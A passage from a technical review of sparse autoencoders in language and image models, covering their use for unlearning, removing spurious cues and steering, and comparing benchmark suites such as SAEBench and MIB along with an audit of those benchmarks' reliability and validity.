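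The gap is less impressive than it looks because the original model scored only about eight points above chance, so a score of 27% already meant that most of its measurable knowledge was gone. A score of 0% shows that the model declined to answer, since a model that had never learned the material would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Li and colleagues also didn't include a raw-activation probe among their baselines. When they examined some of the classifier's false alarms, they found a latent that responded to phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set. The question-mark latent in the DeepMind experiment had the same kind of flaw, and in both cases the team could spot it because the latent was readable.

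### Training latents for isolation

A gate is less helpful when the target closely resembles what should stay. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) studied this with TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about made-up authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Removing latents from a standard SAE damaged the model's knowledge of the other authors almost as much as its knowledge of the targets.

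They blame the SAE's training loss, which falls most when the SAE captures whatever varies most in the activations. In one model, the three main directions of background variation had about 329 times the energy (squared size) of the three main directions left in the forget set after removing that background. By this measure, capturing an extra 1% of the background lowers the loss about three times as much as capturing the whole target. The comparison is rough because what remains after removing the background isn't purely knowledge of the target.

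Their solution adds a loss term that trains an SAE's latents to respond similarly to texts about the same author and differently to other text. They scored latents by dividing each one's average activity on the target by its average activity on the background. For the five highest-scoring latents per author, this ratio averaged 1.9 in the standard SAE and 24.5 in theirs. On three small models, removing these latents was competitive with RMU and another fine-tuning method. But this SAE learns from examples of the target, so its success doesn't show that a general-purpose dictionary would contain such latents.

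Larger dictionaries may also improve isolation. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, suppressed latents in four models trained on TOFU and computed

selectivity = (rise in loss on the forget set) / (rise in loss on the retain set)

As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents, selectivity rose from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.08 to 6.06 in Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps only if the model itself keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart.

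Some of these changes may be unrelated to isolation, because the team replaced each activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction and left out the error e. Zehavi and colleagues found that leaving out e harms a model even before anyone removes a latent. The team also didn't compare this method with any other unlearning method.

### Removing styles and objects from image generators

SAEs can also decompose the activations of diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) removed styles and objects from Stable Diffusion by giving the relevant latents negative values. The benchmark averages how often the target disappears and how often the other styles and objects still appear. SAeUron scored 97.85% on styles, ahead of the next best method at 91.17%. On objects, it scored 83.69%, while SalUn, a fine-tuning method, scored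 94.28%.

Incomplete latents may partly explain the trouble with objects. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) argue that removal is hard because SAEs spread a concept over many latents. They used labels to tie each concept to one latent, which improved the object score by about nine points. However, *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) argues that a single latent can be too restrictive for a concept with finer parts.

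These scores don't measure whether the images still look right. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check images for visible artifacts, such as grey blobs. The model found them in 43% to 61% of images after four kinds of SAE edit, compared with 1% to 2% without editing. The edits had pushed many activations outside their normal range.

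The team then used latents only to find the parts of an image that contained the object, and replaced the activations there with others from the same image. Artifacts fell to between 8% and 22.5%, and the best version scored 95.33% on objects, slightly above SalUn. Replacing only the patches where SAeUron's latents detected the object removed it 49% of the time. Including the neighbouring patches raised this to 85%, so the latents had missed some of the patches that carried the object.

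### Whether the knowledge is gone

Most of these methods don't change the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE and get all the knowledge back, so the methods suit models that people can access only through a company's servers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it may only hide knowledge. Farrell and colleagues cite work on RMU in which removing a single direction from the activations restored a significant fraction of what the model had supposedly forgotten.

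Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to change how a model represents a famous person. They found latents active more often on names the model knew, and others active more often on invented names. They then fine-tuned the weights so that the target's name activated the second group instead of the first. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about the targets fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, while the best baseline, a version of RMU, lowered it to 56.9%. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 57.1%, compared with 71.6% for the best baseline. Accuracy on questions about other people hardly changed.

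They also tested gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget text less likely. Even after they trained the model until it gave few or no correct answers, words related to the target were about as easy to read off the activations as before. Their own method made these words much harder to recover, especially in the middle and later layers, which is better evidence of forgetting than wrong answers alone. But models trained this way still answered about half of the questions correctly, and the training used only the target's name, so the facts may still be recoverable in other ways.

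As another check, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned models on the WMDP-Bio test questions themselves. The RMU model's score recovered quickly. When they kept their clamps on during fine-tuning, the score stayed near chance for about six rounds of training and then rose. Some of that rise may be new learning from the test questions, but the clamps at best delayed it.

### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

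Some edits target an unwanted shortcut instead of a body of knowledge. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, introduced a method for such edits, SHIFT. The task is to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on this data can rely on gender, and no label separates gender from profession.

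In SHIFT, a person reads the latents that affect the classifier's decision and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. For example, the researchers ablated a latent that detects words related to women but kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN". They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on three language models with a newer way of finding the latents. It reports profession accuracy similar to SHIFT's, with gender leakage close to the 50% expected by chance.

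This is a good task for latents, because an ordinary probe trained on the same data would have the same problem. But the task is narrow. It involves only two professions and one cue that everyone knows about in advance. Someone who already suspects that gender is the cue could train a probe on other text labelled by gender and remove the probe's direction. That would be a stronger baseline than a probe trained on the biased data.

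An SAE's dictionary may also be incomplete. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) analyses the same kind of classifier with an SAE specialised for the task, and finds additional latents for gendered pronouns and names that affect the classifier. Someone using the general-purpose SAE couldn't have ablated these latents because its dictionary didn't contain them.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

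Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Sieve*, report a practical task on which SAEs beat the baselines. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B to write code without regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. Repeating the instruction not to use them didn't seem to help. They trained their own SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions, which took only about nine hours of Nvidia GPU time.

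*Sam Marks's Shortform* gives two reasons for the result: good training data for a probe was hard to get, and steering with latents had fewer side effects than the baselines. Marks had long expected interpretability to help where something fundamental prevents people from collecting labels. But here collecting them seemed merely "tricky and annoying", and he weakly guesses that someone very good at making synthetic data could have done it.

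A simple alternative that doesn't touch the activations is to have a program spot regular expressions in the output and make the model rewrite those lines. This needs some custom code, but so does running an SAE. This approach wouldn't work for edits whose success is hard to check automatically, and latents might be more valuable for those.

### Comparing latents with supervised features

When an edit fails, the model may have no suitable direction, or it may have one that the SAE didn't find. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), by Makelov and colleagues, separates these possibilities by building a second dictionary with labels. The task is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

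The supervised dictionary approximated the model's activations very well and gave excellent control over the model's answers. SAEs trained on the task's sentences or on web text had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well. The weaker control is a failure of the SAEs, since the supervised dictionary shows that good directions exist.

The researchers noticed two faults. In feature occlusion, a concept that affects the answer gets no clear latent because a slightly stronger concept overshadows it, so someone editing the model has no clear latent to change. In over-splitting, a simple yes-or-no feature splits into many less readable latents, and someone editing the model has to find them all.

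The supervised dictionary is a demanding standard because it uses labels that an SAE never sees. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* calls it a "skyline", a level to aim for rather than a rival method. The researchers chose the IOI task because it is perhaps the best-studied narrow skill of any real language model. *SAGE* (2024) points out that such comparisons need extensive prior knowledge of how the model does the task, which researchers rarely have.

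## Benchmark suites for sparse autoencoders

Results from single studies are hard to compare because each team picks its own models, SAEs and tasks. If one SAE does well at unlearning in one paper and a different SAE does badly in another, the cause could be the SAEs' design, size or training data, or the test itself. A benchmark suite makes comparison easier by providing a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on a new SAE. Comparisons are clearer if the suite also includes SAEs that differ in only one respect at a time. Because a suite scores the same SAE on several qualities, it can also show when improving one makes another worse.

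Karvonen and colleagues released the full version of SAEBench, the main suite, in March 2025. They trained over 200 SAEs for it, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity. They trained all SAEs for a given model on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. After setup, running every test on a 16,000-latent SAE takes just under two hours on one consumer graphics card.

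### Eight metrics in four groups

Karvonen and colleagues sort their metrics by the quality each one is meant to measure. They describe k-sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic and most of the other tests as relevant to practical problems. The last column below uses a stricter standard, under which a test counts as a downstream task only if its goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability.

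| Group | Metric | What earns a high score | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing | One latent, or a few, detects a labelled concept | Diagnostic |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | The main latent for a concept has no gaps | Diagnostic |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | A short description predicts when a latent is active | Proxy |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from the SAE's copy | Proxy |
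| Disentanglement | RAVEL | An edit changes one fact and spares related ones | Downstream |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | The model loses hazardous knowledge and little else | Downstream |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | A classifier stops relying on an irrelevant cue | Downstream |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Ablating a concept's latents harms only that concept's probe | Diagnostic |

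Detecting a concept is a downstream task, but limiting the detector to one latent also tests whether the SAE has a latent dedicated to that concept. Someone who only wanted a detector would not impose this limit.

### Detection and absorption

The k-sparse probing test uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as telling which language a text is in or what job a biography describes. The main results use k = 1.

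The absorption score extends the first-letter experiments described earlier. For each letter, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe on the activations and treat its direction p, scaled to length one, as the true direction for "starts with S". They then find the SAE's main latent for that letter. If a probe with one more latent has an F1 score at least 0.03 higher, that latent also counts as a main one, since an SAE may split a concept among several latents. On a given token, latent i contributes hᵢ (dᵢ · p) to the "starts with S" direction. If M is the total from the main latents and A is the total from the other latents that contribute positively, then

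absorption = A / (A + M)

If the main latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and a latent for the word itself contributes 3, the absorption is 3/4. Absorption is 0 if the main latents account for all of the direction present in the activation. The reported score is one minus the average absorption over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so higher is better.

The original test for absorption ablated a latent and checked whether the model could still spell. This test fails in later layers because the model has already copied the first letter's identity to another token's activation, so ablating anything at the original token has no effect. The new score works at every layer and also detects partial absorption, where the main latent is still active but weak.

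### Readability and reconstruction

For automated interpretability, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent based on texts that activate it, with the active tokens marked. It then gets the description and 14 new texts in random order, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Four of the texts activate it, and the other ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

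If none of the random texts activated the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten times out of 14, or 71%. A score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and scores for different SAEs can vary only within a fairly narrow range. SAE latents still clearly beat neurons and principal components on this test.

Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when later layers receive the SAE's copy x̂ instead of the activation x. It compares three values of the model's average next-token loss:

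loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

The score is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the normal loss, H* is the loss with the SAE's copy of the activations, and H₀ is the loss when the later layers receive zeros. If these losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, respectively, the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98.

That looks almost perfect mainly because feeding a model zeros does so much damage. A 0.2 rise in the loss means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 18%, which could seriously reduce the model's ability.

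### Separating one concept from another

RAVEL tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. For example, an edit might make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Karvonen and colleagues run the SAE on the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the edited latents, put the result back into the model and have it complete sentences about Paris. The cause score is the rate at which the country changes as intended, and the isolation score is the rate at which other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average.

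The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birthplace, field and gender of Nobel laureates. Copying nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, and copying everything would score roughly the reverse. Both average about 0.5, so the practical minimum is closer to 0.5 than to 0. At the top end, a supervised method that learns its own directions for each attribute scored 0.87.

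The unlearning test clamps latents for hazardous biology. The team tries 16 settings per SAE. Among those that preserve at least 99% of accuracy on unrelated questions, it keeps the one that lowers accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions the most. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so this metric covers only one subject.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates SHIFT, the method for removing a gender cue from a classifier of professions. No person reads the latents. Instead, the team trains a probe for the unwanted cue and ablates the latents that contribute most to it, usually 20. The score is

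SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

with all three accuracies measured on data where gender no longer predicts profession. If the biased classifier gets 60%, ablation raises this to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 90%, then SCR is 15/30 = 0.5. The test uses four pairs of professions, plus four pairs of Amazon product categories where the cue is whether the review is positive.

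SCR needs data with two correlated labels. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a dataset with several classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The team trains a probe for each class, finds the latents that matter most for it, and ablates them:

TPP = (average fall in accuracy for the targeted class's probe) − (average fall for the other classes' probes)

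If ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, "dentist" contributes 0.23 to the score. Ablating latents that represent having any profession would lower every probe's accuracy equally and contribute nothing.

Both tests set latents to zero instead of pushing on them, so they check for completeness as well as isolation.

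### Matryoshka SAEs

One design produced noticeably different results from the other six. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires nested groups of them, such as the first 2,000, the first 10,000 and the whole dictionary, to rebuild the activation separately:

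loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents, and the sum runs over the group sizes. Training also limits the number of active latents, and a small extra term helps keep latents from going permanently inactive. The early latents have to be general because they must reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, which can specialise.

The earlier example of the word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Its activation is (1, 1), one unit each of "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the small group contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the full dictionary adds a latent for "short". In the readable solution, the "starts with S" latent has a value of 1 on this word, so the small group rebuilds (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. With absorption, this latent is inactive, so the small group rebuilds (0, 0), with a squared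 error of 2. The full dictionary rebuilds the activation perfectly in both cases, so training an ordinary SAE favors absorption, which uses fewer active latents. With a penalty of λ on the latents' values, the total Matryoshka loss is 1 + 2λ for the readable solution and 2 + 1.41λ for absorption, so the readable solution has the lower loss when λ is below about 1.7.

Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with known features. In a Matryoshka SAE, unlike an ordinary one, the latent for a general feature stayed active when a more specific feature was present.

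The extra requirements leave Matryoshka SAEs less free to minimise the error of the full copy, so they reconstruct slightly worse.

### Better reconstruction, mixed results elsewhere

Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs for loss recovered below 100 active latents, the sparsity range where the designs differ most. But among the largest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, they scored best on four of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) and best or nearly best on a fifth, k-sparse probing. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

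The rankings of other designs also varied by test. Gated beat P-anneal on reconstruction but lost to it on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues add that several designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the rest of the suite. The SAE that did best on most of the other tests did not have the best reconstruction.

Reconstruction isn't worthless as a guide, though. The original design, with the ReLU encoder and the penalty on the latents' values, reconstructed worst and also came last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Very poor reconstruction does seem to be a bad sign, even if small improvements among the better designs mean little. (The original design did have the best single-latent probes, in large dictionaries with more than 200 latents active.)

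There are reasons to be cautious about the Matryoshka results. The design is meant to fix absorption, so a good absorption score shows that the fix works but doesn't necessarily show that the SAE is more useful. The lead also shrank or disappeared in smaller dictionaries and above 200 active latents, and there was no advantage on SCR on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model that small doesn't represent concepts like professions well enough for the test to work. Karvonen and Neel Nanda also co-wrote both papers, but the SAEs and code are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

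The ranking can depend heavily on training details. In a trial version of the suite from December 2024, the original design seemed to show less absorption than others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved its training, it showed the most. They think this happened because many latents in the earlier SAEs were dead (they never activated), and a dead latent can't absorb anything.

### Size and sparsity

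Larger dictionaries gave better reconstruction and more readable latents, but for most designs they made concepts harder to separate. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also did worse on SCR, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar decline in Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2, which have up to a million latents.

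The team tested whether larger SAEs do worse on SCR only because ablating 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. Most designs still did worse at the larger size when the team ablated anywhere from 5 to 500 latents. They think this is because larger SAEs split concepts into finer pieces, so no small group of latents covers a whole concept. The decline could also be partly due to undertraining, since all sizes were trained on the same amount of text and the team notes that large dictionaries in particular might benefit from more.

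The best sparsity depends on the task. Latents are often easier to interpret when few are active. When more are active, reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP improve, and absorption falls. The best RAVEL and TPP scores came with more than 400 active latents, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. K-sparse probing and SCR scores are sometimes best at intermediate sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a reasonable compromise for an SAE that must serve many purposes. For a single known purpose, it would make more sense to tune the sparsity to that.

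### No total score, and few outside baselines

SAEBench has no overall score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that people care about different qualities, that the metrics differ in scale and noise, and that any choice of weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. Even a plain average would be a choice of weights, since the metrics on which SAEs' scores vary most would dominate it. There is therefore no definite "best SAE on SAEBench" unless one SAE scores highest on every metric. The same problem arises in any attempt to reduce usefulness to one number.

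A more serious limit for judging usefulness is that the suite mainly compares SAEs with other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several tasks, which they say they kept for coverage. Their charts do include principal components. For k-sparse probing, they also compare latents with the same number of single entries of the raw activation, but this is a weak baseline next to a dense linear probe. SAEBench can therefore rank SAEs on a kind of task, but it can't show that any of them is worth using. For example, an SAE could rank first on SCR and still work less well than removing a gender probe's direction from the activations.

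As a control, the team also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of it with random weights, which had learned nothing. SAEs for the real model did much better on k-sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated interpretability, and worse on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the metrics are for comparing SAEs on the same model, and that probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with. The lower probe accuracy may make the TPP comparison misleading. The interpretability result is harder to dismiss, and suggests that an SAE can have quite readable latents without revealing anything the model has learned.

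### A benchmark that includes other methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other kinds of methods. It has two tracks, one for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task and one for finding the variables the model computes with. SAEs are tested in the second track.

The track starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model goes through. To add 17 and 25, it might add 7 and 5, carry a one, and then add the tens. If so, something in its activations should represent the carry. To test a candidate, the researchers also run the model on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and copy the candidate's value from that run into the run on 17 + 25. If the candidate is the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such pairs on which the model gives the answer the hypothesis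 predicts.

The candidate can be a set of neurons (single entries of the activation), principal components or SAE latents. For all three, the researchers train a mask on labelled examples to choose which units to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn new directions instead. The crudest method copies the whole activation. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

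| Method | Carrying the one | Position of the answer (toy questions) | Position of the answer (science exam) | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 54 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Neurons | 47 | 66 | 69 | 68 |
| Principal components | 37 | 53 | 72 | 62 |
| SAE latents | 38 | 58 | 55 | 64 |
| Whole activation | 35 | 46 | 47 | 53 |

The SAEs scored 9, 8, 14 and 4 points below neurons on these four tasks. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons as units for this purpose. On both position tasks, latents at the best single layer did slightly worse than copying the whole activation.

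This is fairly strong evidence against these SAEs, because the same kind of trained mask selected the neurons, the components and the latents. A poor label or an unlucky choice of latent may explain part of the AxBench results, but can't easily explain the gap here. DAS is a less fair comparison, since only its directions could be fitted to each variable. But like the supervised dictionary for GPT-2 Small, it shows that there are better directions than the ones the SAEs found.

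The result covers only variables that researchers specified in advance, and a model may not use all of them. On Gemma-2-2B, every method scored at about chance on the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions can capture. We can therefore learn little about the methods from a low score on this variable.

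Later entries raised the top scores without using SAEs. In a 2025 competition, the only team in this track extended DAS with non-linear functions and reached 84 for a city's continent on the same model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that a flexible enough method might learn to compute the variable rather than find it in the model. A benchmark that scores only whether the answer is right after a swap can't distinguish these cases, so it needs further controls as methods become more powerful.

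### How new dictionaries report their quality

Recent public releases have not settled on SAEBench or any other common test. Google DeepMind trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) evaluate these SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity, by how often latents are active and by automated interpretability. They say there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and they list comparisons with simple baselines on downstream tasks among the open problems that others might tackle with the new SAEs. The team had earlier called for such comparisons but still relied on proxies for this release, though it did use Matryoshka training, the design that did best on SAEBench's other metrics.

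*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents SAEs for seven of the team's language models and is instead organized around applications. These include classifying toxic text in several languages, using the latents that two benchmarks activate to estimate how much they overlap, and training a model not to switch languages halfway through an answer. In one example, a model mixed Chinese into an English reply. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese and suppressed it, and the reply stayed in English. People do run into this problem, but a single example doesn't show how often the fix works, and the team didn't compare its steering examples with simply telling the model to answer in English.

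Other researchers have returned to artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to distinguish better designs from worse ones. Their suite generates activations from 16,384 known features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as features in a language model probably do. An SAE that fails on this data, where every concept is a direction by construction, is unlikely to work on a real model. One design in their tests improved its reconstruction by exploiting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves. This is a clearer case of misleading reconstruction than anything in SAEBench, because the learned features could be checked against the true ones.

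SAEBench now includes a version of k-sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues collected, up from the original five. Chanin, who helped build the suite and calls it the de facto standard, concludes from an audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, including these two.

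## Whether the benchmarks measure feature quality

A benchmark is reliable if the same SAE gets about the same score on every run. It is valid, as we use the term here, if SAEs that have recovered more of the true features get higher scores. This is a narrow form of construct validity, with recovery as the construct. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, the length of an SAE's file name is the same on every run, but it doesn't show how many of the true features the SAE has recovered.

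Chanin's advice against using SCR and TPP comes from an audit of six SAEBench tests: those two, both versions of k-sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL. The audit repeats each test on the same SAE, tracks the scores as SAEs train, and compares some of the scores with how well SAEs actually recover the true features in artificial data.

### Repeat runs on one SAE

Most of these tests involve random choices, such as which latents to describe. Chanin ran each one five times on a public Google SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The variation in this table is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average:

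| Test | Average score | Variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap could be luck. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × s, because both scores vary. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the usual 95% threshold is 2.78 of these standard deviations instead of 1.96:

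minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP, s is about 0.021, so the threshold is 0.083. An SAE must score at least about 0.177, almost twice as much, to be clearly better than one that scores 0.094. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3 s by Chanin's formula (the paper's figure of 1.6 s is too low).

TPP looks especially bad in percentage terms because its scores are close to zero. It is fairer to compare the noise with the differences between SAEs. Chanin also repeated the tests on a 16,000-latent SAE for the same layer. Probing on the 113 datasets gave 0.806 for this SAE and 0.800 for the earlier one, too close for single runs to separate them. SCR is much noisier than probing, but it separated the two more clearly, scoring them 0.287 and 0.174, a gap more than three times its threshold.

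These runs keep the SAE fixed, so they leave out the further variation between SAEs trained from different random starts.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them 28 times during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents. Scores for reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL generally rose as training progressed.

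TPP fell on all four SAEs when the test ablated 50 or more latents, but rose on all four when it ablated 10 or fewer. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, including the usual ones of 10 or 20 ablated latents.

Chanin goes a little too far in saying these declines imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which would be absurd. The trends leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they compare a trained SAE with the same SAE after more training. More training doesn't have to improve every quality, and absorption, for example, is a fault that can lower the training loss. SCR might be falling because the SAEs are getting worse at keeping concepts apart. TPP is harder to defend, because it rises or falls on the same SAEs depending on how many latents the test ablates, so at least one of those settings must be a bad guide to overall quality.

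### Ranking similar SAEs

Researchers often want to compare SAEs that differ in only one setting. To test such a comparison, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, and trained each variant three times from different random starts.

Only seven of the 34 scores in the suite clearly varied more between variants than chance would explain. Three of these measured reconstruction, one measured the share of latents that ever activate, and the other three were RAVEL and two versions of probing on the 113 datasets. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents ablated, each of the three random starts produced a different winner. This is limited evidence against these scores, since Chanin notes that a score with no signal would produce three different winners 38% of the time.

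Chanin also checked whether the scores agree with each other. For each pair of scores, the rank correlation over four SAEs is

ρ = 1 − D/10

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each SAE's two ranks. If both scores put the SAEs in the same order, ρ is 1, and if the orders are reversed, it is −1. The average was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Among the variants, even probing with one latent and probing with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.4.

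The figure of +0.44 is inflated because many of the scores come from the same test at different settings. The figure of +0.08 may be low because the tests are too noisy to detect real differences, or because the variants hardly differ in most of the qualities the tests are supposed to measure. Either way, a researcher who changes one setting and reruns the suite will usually not learn whether the change helped.

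### Artificial data with 16,384 known features

An SAE's reconstruction error is stable and distinguishes similar SAEs well, but it is a poor guide to whether the SAE has found the right features. To test whether a metric is a good guide, researchers need SAEs for which they can calculate how well each one recovered the right features. Chanin used the artificial data from SynthSAEBench for this.

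To build it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and push them slightly apart. Each still has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, on average, so the features interfere with each other. They then generate each activation in four steps:

1. They choose which features are present. The commonest have a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
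2. They apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees with four children per parent. A child can be present only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog, and siblings can't be present together.
3. They give each present feature a strength, typically 4 or 5. A child is stronger when its parent is.
4. They multiply each present feature's direction by its strength and add the results, plus a constant offset.

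About 34 features are present at a time. The SAE receives only their sum and has to learn the directions from it. The standard test gives the SAE 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably have too few latents as well.

One recovery score compares directions. A program pairs every latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the closest overall match, and then computes

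recovery = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the pairs

where wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, dᵢ is the direction of its paired feature, and both have length one. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best pairing has cosines of 1 and 0.8, so recovery is 0.9. The other score uses each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and averages the F1 scores.

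The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Latents therefore do worse than probes even when every concept is a direction and only a few are present at once. Latents also do worse than probes on language models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that those models represent concepts in some more complicated way.

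### Benchmark scores compared with true recovery

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, with five designs at seven levels of sparsity each, and made artificial versions of three tests. A probing task might be to detect feature 1,347, or at least one of two features, since a human concept may not match a single feature. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real model, so Chanin couldn't check either this way.

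These are the rank correlations between the test scores and the directional recovery score. The first column of numbers uses one latent for probing and 10 for the ablation tests, and the second uses 16 and 500:

| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.60 |

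Probing is the only test with a clear positive correlation in every case. The correlation is weaker for single features with 16 latents because the task is too easy. Almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe needs only some latents whose values change when the feature is present, wherever their decoder directions point, and 16 latents can compensate for errors in individual latents. Combinations of features are harder to detect, so better SAEs have more room to score higher.

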